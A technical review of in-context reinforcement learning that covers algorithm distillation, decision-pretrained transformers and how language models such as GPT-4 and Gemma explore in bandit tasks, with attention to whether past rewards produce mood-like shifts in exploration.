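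A short context could also produce a task-wide shift in a second way. Learning histories run from failure to success, and the source algorithm usually explores most at the beginning, so failure and exploration occur together in the training data. A model that can see only a few recent episodes could use poor rewards as a sign that the source was still at an early stage, and explore more as a result. A run of bad luck late in a task might then set off broad exploration, even if the values of the individual options did not justify it. From outside this would look like a change of mood, but it would come from an estimate of how far learning had progressed.

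Laskin and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether reward history biases later behaviour. They filled the algorithm distillation model's context with records from different stages of the source's training on a new Dark Room task, from nearly random to nearly expert, and let the model continue. It improved from every starting point until it was near-optimal, and it did so faster when the records were better. A model trained only on expert behaviour roughly maintained whatever level it was given. Past success clearly affected later behaviour, but the better records also contained more information about where the goal was. To isolate the effect of reward, an experimenter would have to vary the number of rewards in the record while keeping its information about the goal the same.

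### Inherited faults

An imitator should inherit the source algorithm's weaknesses along with its strengths. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, point out that many source algorithms change their policy in small steps, and some deliberately prevent abrupt changes. These algorithms therefore keep repeating poor actions for a while after they have found something better. An imitator will learn the same slowness, although it could have acted on the discovery at once.

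Son and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next observation and reward as well as the source's action. The model could then propose several actions, simulate the outcome of each and take the most promising. This planning improved results in Dark Room. With the extra training but no planning, performance was about the same as with ordinary imitation. The network could evidently extract information from its context that imitation alone did not use. On five simulated robot-arm tasks, however, adding planning to algorithm distillation raised the success rate in three and lowered it slightly in two.

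In *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the training data instead. They scored each history by how much the source algorithm improved and how small its drops in reward were, then made high-scoring histories more likely to enter the training set. This raised the average return of algorithm distillation by 8.8% across four grid worlds. When 30% of the histories came from agents acting at random, filtering raised the average return by 27.8%, but most of that came from a 90.7% gain in Dark Room, while the gain in Key-to-Door was 1.2%.

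In these experiments, models that imitated better learners performed better. The experiments don't show which behaviours the models copied, and in particular they don't compare how a model and its source learner react to a losing streak. Filtering might create a new weakness, because it removes many of the histories in which a learner fails for a long time. A model trained on the remaining histories would have few examples to imitate when it kept failing itself.

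### Less data and longer memory

Algorithm distillation is also hard to train reliably. The ability to learn in context can appear late in training and then fade, and the loss doesn't reliably indicate whether the model has it. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) tries to address this by building in a mechanism that transformers otherwise have to learn. An induction head is a part of the attention system that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves what came after it. The n-gram version matches a sequence of $n$ tokens instead. In a grid world, this lets the model find the last time it was in the same position and retrieve what happened next.

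With 1,000 histories in Dark Room, it took about 20 random trials of training settings to find a good combination for the modified model, and more than 400 for ordinary algorithm distillation. In Key-to-Door, the modified model came close to the best possible score with 7.5 million recorded steps. Zisman and colleagues compare this with 204.8 million in Laskin and colleagues' work, a 27-fold reduction. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the larger figure counts every step the source generated, although Laskin and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the episodes and never tried to find the smallest sufficient dataset. But ordinary distillation did fail when Zisman and colleagues tried it on the small dataset. Neither method could generalise from only 10 goals.

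Shuffling the matches, so that the head retrieved the wrong moments, made the model no better than one without the head. The benefit therefore depends on finding the right earlier moment. Some of what looks like learning from reward could also come from a fairly simple lookup of what followed last time.

Ma and colleagues' method, from September 2026, shortens the context. A second transformer compresses older steps into a small, fixed number of memory tokens, and the model chooses actions from these tokens and the most recent steps. Whenever the recent steps fill their allotted space, the second transformer updates the memory. In their bandit experiment, 15 memory tokens and up to 50 recent steps replaced a context of up to 300 steps, and each choice took 16% as much computation. Training is harder, because errors have to pass back through repeated rounds of compression. In Key-to-Door,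 both this model and ordinary distillation did worse than methods that used extra information, such as the optimal actions. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the source algorithm.

The bandit experiment also included runs of zero reward. Models made 50 pulls, went through a delay of random actions that earned no reward, and then made 50 more pulls on the same arms. A separate signal marked the delay steps as distractions, and UCB did not update its statistics during them. The ideal response was to resume as if there had been no delay. All the models had trained on delays of 50 steps.

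The model trained by ordinary distillation with a short context began exploring again after the delay. Its context held 50 steps, so by the end of the delay it contained only distractions and no record of the arms. The model explored again because it had lost that record, not because it had gone a long time without reward.

A version with a long context handled a delay of 50 steps but did much worse at 100 and 200, even though the useful record was still in its context. The zero rewards during the delay could have caused this, but a more mundane possibility is that the model was using positions it hadn't trained on. It used a learned label for each position in the context, and its training sequences were 150 steps long, so with a delay of 100, all 50 of the later pulls fell outside the trained positions. A control with equally long delays but high rewards would help to separate the two explanations.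 The compressed-memory model matched UCB at every delay.

### Rewards from before a change

Remembering old rewards slows a learner's adaptation when the task changes. Suppose arm A has averaged a reward of 0.8 over 50 pulls, B has averaged 0.5, and A then drops to 0.2. A simple running average for A takes another 50 pulls of A to fall to B's level. If A had averaged 0.8 over 200 pulls, it would take another 200. UCB's bonus would make the learner return to B sooner, but the old rewards would still inflate its estimate of A.

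In their July 2026 survey, Run and Ding frame this as whether each part of the context is still valid, meaning that the model makes better decisions with it than without it. Age alone doesn't determine validity, since an old record becomes useful again if the earlier conditions return. They distinguish several failures. In stale imitation, the model keeps copying behaviour that earned high rewards before the change. In context inertia, a long old record outweighs the new evidence, so the model changes its behaviour late even though it receives the new rewards. In over-forgetting, the opposite failure, the model discards too much of the old record, which slows it down when an earlier situation returns.

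Algorithm distillation seems especially exposed to the first two. Each of Laskin and colleagues' histories covers a single task that never changes, so an action that has reliably brought reward remains a good one. Run and Ding suggest that a model trained on these histories may learn to keep relying on old high-reward behaviour. In Dark Room the problem is more basic. If the goal moves, the history includes a cell that once gave a point and now gives nothing. No training task could have produced such a history, so the loss doesn't constrain what the model does next. Including task changes in the training histories should help, provided the source algorithm recovers from them reasonably well.

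A limited context offers some protection against outdated history. In Dark Room, a model that sees only four episodes loses all trace of the old goal within four episodes of a change. The same forgetting hurt Ma and colleagues' short-context model, whose task had stayed the same. Their compressed memory keeps older information, which could hurt the model if the task changed, but they did not test this. Run and Ding warn that compressed memories in general can make outdated information hard to remove.

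The survey mainly offers a framework and proposes tests, so it remains uncertain how severe these failures are in practice. One proposed test varies the length of the record from before the change while keeping the evidence from after it the same. If the model takes longer to adapt when the old record is longer, it has context inertia. This would still be option-specific learning, but with an outdated estimate. To test whether old successes had also made the model bolder in general, an experimenter could add a new arm at the moment of the change and see whether the length of the winning record affects how soon the model tries it. The training tasks would need independent arms, since otherwise a long winning record could be a good reason to expect more from the new arm.

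## Decision-pretrained transformers: predicting the best action from past interactions

A transformer trained by algorithm distillation copies another learner's reactions to wins and losses, including its poor reactions. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the decision-pretrained transformer, which also reads a record of actions and rewards but is trained to predict the best action in the task instead of the action a learner took next. Nothing in its training encourages exploration, yet it explores about as well as algorithms designed to explore. How it should react to a run of good or bad luck depends on the range of tasks it was trained on.

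### Training on the right answer

To make one training example, the researchers draw a task at random, such as a bandit with particular payouts, and collect a dataset of interactions with it. The actions in this dataset can be chosen at random. They then draw a query state, a situation in which the model has to act, and label it with the best action, which they know because they built the task. A bandit has only one state, so the label is the best arm.

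Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{j}\log M_\theta\!\left(a^* \mid s_{\text{query}},\, D_j\right)$$

where $M_\theta$ is the transformer, $D_j$ is the first $j$ interactions in the dataset, $s_{\text{query}}$ is the query state and $a^*$ is the best action. The label stays the same as $j$ grows, so the model practises giving the answer after one interaction, after two, and so on. When the record is short, nobody could know the answer, and the model does best by spreading its probability over the arms that might still turn out to be right.

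In the basic bandit experiments, Lee and colleagues shuffled the interactions and gave the model no position labels. This training doesn't teach the model to treat a recent losing streak differently from the same losses scattered through the record, so it should show nothing like mood as Eldar and colleagues define it, which depends on whether things are getting better or worse.

The trained model can be used offline or online. Offline, it receives a fixed dataset and takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability. Online, it starts with an empty dataset, samples an action from its predicted probabilities, adds the result to the dataset and repeats.

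### Why the model explores

Imagine collecting all the training examples with the same record, and finding that arm A was best in 34% of them and arm B in 66%. The loss is lowest when the model gives exactly those probabilities. For a bandit, the ideal model is therefore

$$M_\theta(a \mid D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[a = a^*_\tau\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a possible task, and the last term is 1 if $a$ is the best action in that task and 0 otherwise. Drawing an action from these probabilities has the same effect as drawing a task in proportion to its probability and taking the best action for it, which is posterior sampling.

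Because the best action depends on the task, the probabilities of the tasks remain in the formula, whereas they cancel out for a model distilled from UCB.

For example, a model might be trained on two tasks that occur equally often. Arm A wins with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.4 in task 1, while in task 2 the probabilities are 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B. A is the best arm only in task 1, so the probability of choosing A equals the probability of task 1.

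| Record so far | Probability of record in task 1 | Probability of record in task 2 | Chooses A | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| A wins | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% | 27% |
| A wins, A loses | 0.16 | 0.21 | 43% | 57% |
| A wins, A loses, B wins | 0.064 | 0.126 | 34% | 66% |

After the third result, A's expected reward is 0.47 and B's is 0.53. The model still chooses A on about a third of its turns because the results so far leave it uncertain which action is better, whereas a learner that always chose the action with the higher expected reward would choose B every time. As evidence accumulates, the model gradually stops exploring.

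Lee and colleagues prove that a decision-pretrained transformer behaves exactly like posterior sampling if the model matches the training distribution perfectly, the training data covers every record the model could meet, and the data collector chose actions based only on what had already happened in the task. When episodes have several steps, the proof also requires training the model to take the episode's earlier states and actions as input, so that it acts on one guess about the task throughout. The navigation experiments left out this input, so their models only approximate posterior sampling.

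The condition about inside knowledge matters because an informed collector's choices are themselves evidence about which action is best. If an expert supplies the data for a two-armed bandit and picks the best arm 75% of the time, each pull of A triples the odds that A is best, regardless of the reward, so three pulls multiply the odds by 27. A model trained on such data and then run online would fill the record with its own choices, and each pull of A would make the next one more likely. This could look like confidence after success even if no pull had been rewarded.

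In *In-Context Curiosity*, Yang and Chen (2025) found that their decision-pretrained transformers had higher regret when test rewards were noisier than in training. Adding a training term that favoured arms with poorly predicted payouts made regret rise more slowly as noise increased, and it helped more when the training data leaned towards the expert's choices. The benefit faded at the highest noise levels.

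### Results on bandits and navigation

Lee and colleagues' basic task had five arms. They drew each arm's average payout independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the rewards varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. Online, the model had about the same regret as UCB and Thompson sampling on 200 new tasks of 500 pulls. Offline, it matched Thompson sampling and clearly beat the rule of picking the arm with the highest observed average. That rule can pick a worse arm that was rarely pulled and happened to pay well.

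The linear bandit experiments show more about carry-over between arms. The payouts of all ten arms depended on the same two hidden numbers, so each pull gave information about the other arms. The transformer learned to use this connection even though its training data came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored it. It did much better than that algorithm and nearly as well as LinUCB, which is given how each arm depends on the hidden numbers. LinUCB estimates those numbers by regression and adds a bonus for arms whose payouts remain uncertain.

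A model distilled from the same Thompson sampling algorithm should have copied its failure to use results from one arm to estimate the others. A decision-pretrained transformer learns to carry information between arms from its training tasks. In these tasks, a good result on one arm raised the estimates for some arms and lowered them for others, so the experiment doesn't show a general response to good results.

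For navigation, Lee and colleagues used a version of Dark Room with 100 cells and 100 steps per episode. The agent earned a point for every step it spent on the goal. They trained the model on 80 goals and tested it on the other 20. Given a record of random wandering that had earned 1.1 points on average, the model earned 61.5. If the record included a visit to the goal, the model went straight there. Algorithm distillation, which learns only to improve on the behaviour in its context, did worse when given random records. Online, the decision-pretrained model also solved the tasks faster than algorithm distillation and ended with a higher return than RL².

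It also did well in a 3D room with coloured boxes, working from images. That is a weaker test of generalisation because there were only four possible tasks, all in the training data.

The bandit model also handled different amounts of noise and win-or-lose rewards. In another version of Dark Room, the goal stayed in one corner but the researchers scrambled which action moved the agent in which direction. From 100 recorded steps, the model adapted to all 20 new arrangements and matched the optimal return of 83. In Dark Room, labels from agents trained with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm worked about as well as perfect labels.

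*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) scaled the method up to 209 training tasks in ten domains, including robot control, driving and the heating of buildings. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the performance of the agents that supplied the training data, the model scored between 78 and 102 on unseen tasks in four of the domains. But the context in these tests contained expert demonstrations, so the model could have scored well by imitating the expert rather than by learning from reward.

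### When the data collector and the expert differ

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) provides a theory that covers both training methods. It distinguishes the algorithm that collects the record from the expert that supplies the actions to predict. In algorithm distillation these are the same. In decision pretraining, the expert has access to the optimal action, which the collecting algorithm usually lacks. With both methods, the trained model approximates the average of the expert's action probabilities, given the record so far. In decision pretraining, drawing actions from that average is Thompson sampling.

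If each reward is at most 1 in size, the difference in total reward between the trained model and this target is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns, $n$ is the number of training records, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the variety of learners the network could represent, $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best of them is from the target, and $c$ is a constant. $\mathcal{R}$ measures the mismatch between collector and target, and is large when the target would often produce records that the collector rarely produces.

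In extreme cases, $\mathcal{R}$ grows quickly with the number of pulls. If a collector chooses between two arms at random and the target always pulls A, the collector has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the target's record of ten pulls. $\mathcal{R}$ is then 1,024, and keeping the part of the bound that depends on $n$ the same takes 1,024 times as many records. With 20 pulls, the factor exceeds a million. In algorithm distillation, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1. These are worst-case guarantees, and Lee and colleagues' models did well with far less data than such factors suggest.

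Lin and colleagues also prove that a transformer can approximate LinUCB and Thompson sampling on linear bandits, using a number of layers that grows roughly with the square root of $T$. In their construction, the layers carry out the regression by repeatedly correcting an estimate of the hidden numbers. This proves that suitable weights exist, but a trained network could make similar choices using a different computation.

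Their experiments used an eight-layer transformer and 200 turns per task. On linear bandits with ten arms, a model distilled from 100,000 LinUCB records came close to LinUCB and beat Thompson sampling. On bandits with five independent arms and win-or-lose rewards, they trained a model to predict the best arm. Half the training records came from random choices and half from Thompson sampling. Although every label was correct, the model closely followed Thompson sampling and shared its weakness on these tasks, where Thompson sampling did worse than UCB.

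One remedy for the mismatch is to train the model partly on its own behaviour. In *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) began with records from a fixed collector, then switched to a mixture in which two-thirds came from the current transformer. This improved training. On tasks of up to about 50 turns, their models explored less than UCB and Thompson sampling and had lower regret, because there was little time to benefit from exploration.

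### Training without the right answers

Outside simulations, the best action is often unknown. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight in training to actions that seem better than average, and reports that this method often performs about as well as decision pretraining. Two other variants change what the model learns about the level of reward.

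*Pretraining Decision Transformers with Reward Prediction for In-Context Multi-task Structured Bandit Learning* (Mukherjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) trains a transformer to predict the reward of each arm. The model then chooses the arm with the highest predicted reward, or samples an arm, favouring those with higher predictions. On linear bandits with ten arms and only 25 turns, it matched LinUCB without being given information about how the arms were related. It also beat a version of decision pretraining whose training labels were guesses at the best arm, made from the data. Guesses based on 25 turns are often wrong, so this result is weak evidence about how the method compares with decision pretraining on correct labels.

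The method worked because the arms were related in the same way in every task. When Mukherjee and colleagues replaced all ten arms with new ones in each task, the method lost its advantage and did about as well as ordinary Thompson sampling.

Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, replaced all numerical rewards with preferences. The context contains pairs of actions or pairs of whole attempts, and each pair is labelled with the preferred one. Their method for pairs of actions raises the probability of the preferred action and lowers that of the other by a smaller amount, so it doesn't need the best action as a label either. Standard decision pretraining did best in Dark Room, though the preference-based models matched it when the context was of high quality. On a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the method for pairs of actions beat standard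 decision pretraining. Whole attempts were harder to learn from. All the preferences were synthetic, and those between actions were based on which action was better in the long run, so a single comparison could be more informative than a single reward.

These variants would be useful for studying mood-like effects. A model that predicts rewards has to get their level right, so its average prediction shows how favourable it expects the task to be. A model that sees only preferences can't respond to the level of reward itself, because adding the same amount to the rewards of two actions doesn't change which one is better. It might still respond to something that correlated with that level in training.

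### Favourability as part of the posterior

A decision-pretrained transformer has no built-in variable for how favourable its environment is. An ideal one could track this only through the probabilities it gives to different tasks. Good results make the higher-paying training tasks more likely, but this can affect the model's estimate for an untried arm only if some training tasks had higher payouts across their arms than others. In Lee and colleagues' basic bandits, the arms' payouts were independent, so an ideal model learns about each arm only from that arm's results.

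A posterior sampler chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one. On the earlier rich and poor tasks, a shared type therefore makes the model more likely to try B after four wins on A. It also makes the model less likely to switch to B after four losses on A (65% instead of 82%).

A win on one arm can make a posterior sampler less likely to choose that arm again. For example, it might face either a rich task, in which arm A wins 60% of the time and arm B 90%, or an equally common poor task, in which A wins 30% and B 10%. One win on A raises the probability of the rich task from 50% to 67%. B is the best arm in that task, so the probability of choosing A falls from 50% to 33%. Each arm's separate record can't explain this drop, which follows from the probabilities the sampler assigns to the two tasks. Reward history affects an ideal posterior sampler's choices only through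 these probabilities.

### Tasks richer or poorer than any in training

Posterior sampling can only draw tasks that had some prior probability. If a task paid more than any in training, the ideal model would treat its arms as belonging to the highest-paying training tasks that roughly fit the past interactions. Lee and colleagues used payouts between 0 and 1, so we can calculate how the model should behave in such a task.

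An ideal learner with that range of payouts built in pulls each of two arms ten times. If the arms pay 0.7 and 0.4 on average, it will choose the better one about 99% of the time on its next turn. If both pay 0.8 more (1.5 and 1.2), the figure drops to about 70%, because the learner estimates that both arms pay just below 1 and can barely tell them apart. The same happens at the other end of the range, with average payouts of −0.2 and −0.5.

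The learner behaves differently in the two cases once it chooses its own pulls. In the task that is too rich, each pull of an arm moves its estimate closer to the ceiling of 1 and makes the learner more likely to pull it again. The learner tends to stay with whichever arm it has pulled most, though it comes to favour the better arm in the long run. In the task that is too poor, each pull moves the estimate closer to the floor and makes the learner more likely to switch. It never settles on one arm, and it pulls the better arm only about 61% of the time, however long the task lasts.

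Wittmann and colleagues' macaques also switched more readily when rewards were scarce. This learner does so only because its prior covers too narrow a range of rewards.

A real transformer may not behave this way, because training puts little constraint on its response to records it almost never saw. The available guarantees don't help. Lee and colleagues' regret bound for multi-step tasks grows with the largest ratio between a task's probability in testing and its probability in training, which is infinite for a task that training left out. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove that starting from the wrong probabilities costs Thompson sampling at most

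$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B$$

in total reward, where $H$ is the number of turns, $B$ is the largest possible gap between arms, and $\mathrm{TV}$ runs from 0 for identical task distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Over ten turns with a gap of at most 1, a $\mathrm{TV}$ of 0.01 costs at most 2 points. With no overlap the limit is 200 points, which is useless because no learner could lose more than 10.

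Lee and colleagues tested generalisation to changes in the noise, the type of reward, the goals and the effects of actions, but not to overall reward levels outside the training range. Lin and colleagues mention that their transformers generalised poorly in early experiments when the reward distribution shifted, but they give no figures and don't say whether rewards had gone up or down. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses a design that would suit such a test, but applies it to prediction problems, training transformers on tasks centred on zero and measuring their errors as the test tasks move away from zero.

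The equivalent test for bandits would be to add the same amount to every arm's payout and record how often the model switches arms. The gaps between arms would stay the same, so any change in switching would be a response to the level of reward. Training a second model on a wider range of payouts would show whether the first model's narrow training range caused the change.

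## Language models as bandit learners

The transformers described so far learn from reward because researchers trained them on records of learning or on tasks with known answers. Developers instead train a general language model such as GPT-4 to predict the next token in a large body of text, then refine it to follow instructions. Nobody specifies which bandit tasks the model should expect, so researchers can't work out in advance how it should respond to a run of lucky rewards.

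Careful tests in 2024 found that language models explored badly in bandit tasks. Newer models do much better on simple versions of these tasks, but the older failures still matter because several of them could be mistaken for a reaction to good or bad luck.

### What goes into the prompt

A short program runs the task by sending the model a prompt that describes the situation, names the options and gives the results so far. The model replies, and the program finds the chosen option in the reply, draws a reward for it and writes the result into the next prompt. A task of 100 turns takes 100 separate calls to the model, and only the prompt carries information from one call to the next.

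In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had the model choose which of several buttons to press in one scenario and which advertisement to show to users in another. Some prompts mentioned the need to balance exploration and exploitation, while others did not.

The history can take two forms. A raw history lists every turn in order, for example a reward of 0.3 from green, then 0.1 from blue, then −0.5 from orange. A summarised history gives only the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm. The summary saves the model some arithmetic but omits the order of events, so a losing streak as such can affect the model only if it sees a raw history.

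Experimenters also choose how to obtain the model's decision. They can ask for a single arm, or ask for a probability for each arm and have the program draw from those probabilities. They can ask for the answer alone or let the model reason in writing first, which is known as chain of thought. A setting called temperature controls randomness: at 0 the model always produces its most probable next token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to their probabilities. The handling of invalid replies can also matter. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), the program picked an arm at random whenever a reply contained no valid choice, so a model that garbled its answers more often after losses would seem to explore more after losses.

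### Suffix failure

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In their main task, one of five arms gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others did so 40% of the time. Each run lasted 100 turns. They varied the prompt in five ways, with two options for each, which gave 32 prompt designs. GPT-4 was expensive, so they tested it on only ten combinations of prompt and temperature, with ten runs of each.

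A run has a suffix failure from turn $t$ if the player never chooses the best arm from that turn to the end. In this report's first example, the player lost on arm C once and then stuck with B, so the run has a suffix failure from turn 4. Giving the player more turns in such a run wouldn't help.

A greedy player, who tries each arm once and then always takes the one with the best average, is prone to abandoning the best arm. On the five-armed task, the best arm loses its first pull 40% of the time, and at least one of the other four wins its first pull 87% of the time. When both happen, which is 35% of the time, the greedy player never returns to the best arm. Later losses can also make the player abandon it. In simulations, 48% of greedy runs ignored the best arm for the whole second half of the task, compared with 2% for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling.

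GPT-4 did about as badly as the greedy player. With the plainest prompt, which had a raw history, no hint about exploring and no written reasoning, five of its ten runs never chose the best arm in the second half. In a longer test of 500 turns, more than 60% of the 20 runs had suffix failures. At 100 turns, the average reward would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4's median reward with this prompt was higher than UCB's, because the runs that happened to settle on the best arm did so very early.

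The only combination of model and prompt that explored adequately was GPT-4 at temperature 0 with the button scenario, a hint to explore, a summarised history and a repeated request for step-by-step reasoning. It had suffix failures in 3% of 40 runs of 200 turns, compared with 12% when a raw history replaced the summary. The difference is about four runs, so it is less certain that the summary helped than that the plain prompt failed.

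Some combinations failed in the opposite way. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked GPT-4 for probabilities, it had no suffix failures, but it kept choosing all five arms at similar rates and made little use of what it had learned. It would still have scored well on a measure of exploration alone.

In another test, GPT-3.5 and the standard bandit algorithms each made one choice after being given ready-made histories of 30 turns. UCB, one of those algorithms, picked the least-tried arm in 46% of histories made by random choices, but in only 9% of histories that UCB itself had made. Whether the next choice looks bold therefore depends heavily on how the history was produced. This matters for research on mood-like effects, which often gives a model a ready-made record of wins or losses. Running an ordinary bandit algorithm on the same records would show how much of the apparent boldness to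 expect from any competent learner.

### Reading the record and acting on it

To do well on a bandit task, a model has to interpret its record of past results correctly and also try arms for which it has few results. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested these skills separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* In their simplest puzzle, the model received a full record for five arms, with the same number of results for each, and had to name the arm with the best average.

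GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially when the record was long or the top two averages were close. A later version of the paper added GPT-5-mini, which was right every time. GPT-4 therefore probably struggled in the earlier experiments partly because it misread raw histories. Misreading can look like exploration because the model chooses an arm that isn't the best so far, but the choice is accidental and doesn't necessarily favour the arms that most need testing. GPT-5-mini's perfect score doesn't show that it would explore well, because the puzzle supplied all the information in advance.

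Newer models still struggled when the best arm depended on context, such as a pair of numbers. Linear regression beat every language model that Harris and Slivkins tested on these puzzles, including GPT-5.2. It also beat them on a text-based puzzle with nonlinear rewards, although it was right only 70% of the time. On the numerical puzzle, GPT-4 did better than GPT-5.2 once GPT-4 could run Python code.

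The exploration half of their study used language models to draw up shortlists from very large sets of options. For each of 943 users of a film website, a model proposed ten films, and UCB then learned which of the ten the user liked. Shortlists from Mistral-7B led to 29% more reward than random ones. This gain relies on knowledge about films. The models proposed their lists before any rewards had arrived, so the result doesn't show how they respond to rewards.

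Schmied and colleagues tested exploration in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. On tasks with ten arms and 50 turns, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the larger two tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models mostly stopped trying new arms after about ten turns and kept choosing the best of those they had tried. When the program made them try every arm once at the start, the largest model performed almost as well as UCB, so it could choose sensibly between arms it had tried but didn't try enough of them on its own.

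Explaining the right method to the model didn't solve this. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's value and act on the result. It correctly identified the best arm by this method 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best arm among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.) They call this the knowing-doing gap. The two choices differ only when the arm identified by the calculation is untried, so this is the same reluctance to try new arms, despite a correct calculation. It also means that a model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of what determines its choice. If a model writes that it is being careful after some losses, researchers still have to check whether its choices have become more careful.

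### Learning from successes and failures

Language models can learn a good deal from reward in tasks that look less like slot machines. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. After each answer, the record showed whether the category was correct but never gave the right category when the model was wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, improved from 6.2% to 72.2% accuracy on questions held back for testing.

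Part of the improvement came from how the program chose which past answers to show the model. It discarded every wrong answer and included each past success in a given prompt with a probability of 10%. The changing selection made the model's guesses more varied, which helped it find correct categories it had not yet tried. When the prompt instead contained all past answers, right and wrong, the models learned very little. Rewards were still essential, since the models showed almost no improvement with either method when rewards were removed or reversed.

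It is odd that failures did harm. A wrong answer rules out only one of 77 categories, so it carries little information, but a good learner could ignore it. Monea and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble learning from mistakes without explicit reasoning. A likely reason is that the models copy wrong answers, since the record shows a question followed by a category whether the answer was right or wrong. A long record of failure might also have made the models worse at the task in general, which would be closer to a mood. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every failure in the record included a wrong category.

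A larger model did use its failures. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to combine four numbers to make 24. It had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, and the prompt contained all its earlier attempts with numerical scores. The instructions alternated between trying something different and building on the best attempts. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% when it made 50 independent attempts. GPT-4.1 also produced the scores itself, by judging after each step how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24, so it improved without outside feedback.

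Failures were probably more useful here than in the banking task because every attempt was at the same problem, so each failure narrowed down what was left to try. The method also worked in creative writing and in simulated science experiments, where GPT-4.1 mini scored about 20% higher with it than with rival methods.

Performance fell when the prompt kept only the last three attempts, and also when the program changed every score to zero. Song and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the model learns from the scores. But changing every score to zero both removes the information about which attempts were better and makes every attempt look like a failure. Setting every score to the maximum would remove the same information while making every attempt look like a success. If the model then did better than it did with zeros, the general level of reward would have affected its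 performance independently of any information about which attempts were better.

Dueling bandits avoid this problem because, like the preference data described earlier, they carry no information about the level of reward. The player picks two arms on each turn and learns only which one won. *Beyond Numeric Rewards* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best language models quickly included the best arm in their pairs but failed to settle on it, even when the prompt told them to exploit what they had learned. This failure can't have been a response to high or low reward in the environment.

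### Training language models to explore

Developers can improve a language model's exploration by changing its weights. They can use supervised fine-tuning on the choices of a good algorithm, much as in algorithm distillation, or reinforcement learning on the model's own choices.

Schmied and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on UCB's choices brought the smallest Gemma model to about UCB's level. Reinforcement learning on the task's rewards also lowered regret, but the share of arms the model tried rose by only 12%. An extra reward during training for trying each new arm raised that share much more, from 50% to 70%.

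Lower regret can hide a new weakness, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Greedy Wins*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on five-armed tasks of 50 turns, with summarised histories, and tested them on 64 runs of 300 turns. Some models learned from the task's own rewards. Others learned from UCB, either by supervised fine-tuning or by receiving a point in training whenever their choice matched UCB's. The results for the model with 7 billion parameters were:

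| Learner | Turns on which it chose the best arm | Runs in which it never chose the best arm after turn 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the task's rewards | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on UCB | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Reinforcement learning to match UCB | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Greedy player | 71.7% | 25.0% |

The model trained to match UCB chose the best arm more often than UCB did, but it also permanently abandoned that arm in more runs. The counts are small (9.4% is six runs and 4.7% is three), so the ranking of the trained models is uncertain. Every training method produced some of these failures and the untrained model had none, which is more informative than the ranking.

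The trained model's written reasoning suggests how this happened. In the version of UCB used for this training, an arm's bonus was

$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a}}$$

where $t$ is the current turn and $N_a$ the number of pulls of the arm. An arm's bonus grows while the learner neglects it, so UCB eventually returns to every arm. In 98% of its explanations, the trained model used a formula with $\log(N_a+1)$ in place of $\log t$. An arm's bonus then stays frozen until the model pulls it again.

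Suppose an arm has had three unlucky pulls and its average is 0.6 below the leader's. Under UCB, its bonus is 0.50 at turn 20 and 0.69 at turn 300. By then the leader's bonus has shrunk to 0.07, so UCB pulls the arm again. Under the trained model's formula, the arm's bonus stays at 0.34 and the arm is never pulled again. Three bad results can therefore change behaviour permanently, but only towards the arm that produced them.

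The training method encouraged this because, late in a task, UCB nearly always picks the arm with the best average. A model can therefore earn most of the available points by doing the same and neglecting the rare exploratory choices. Chen and colleagues also noticed that when the model departed from its own formula, it took the arm with the best average more than 86% of the time.

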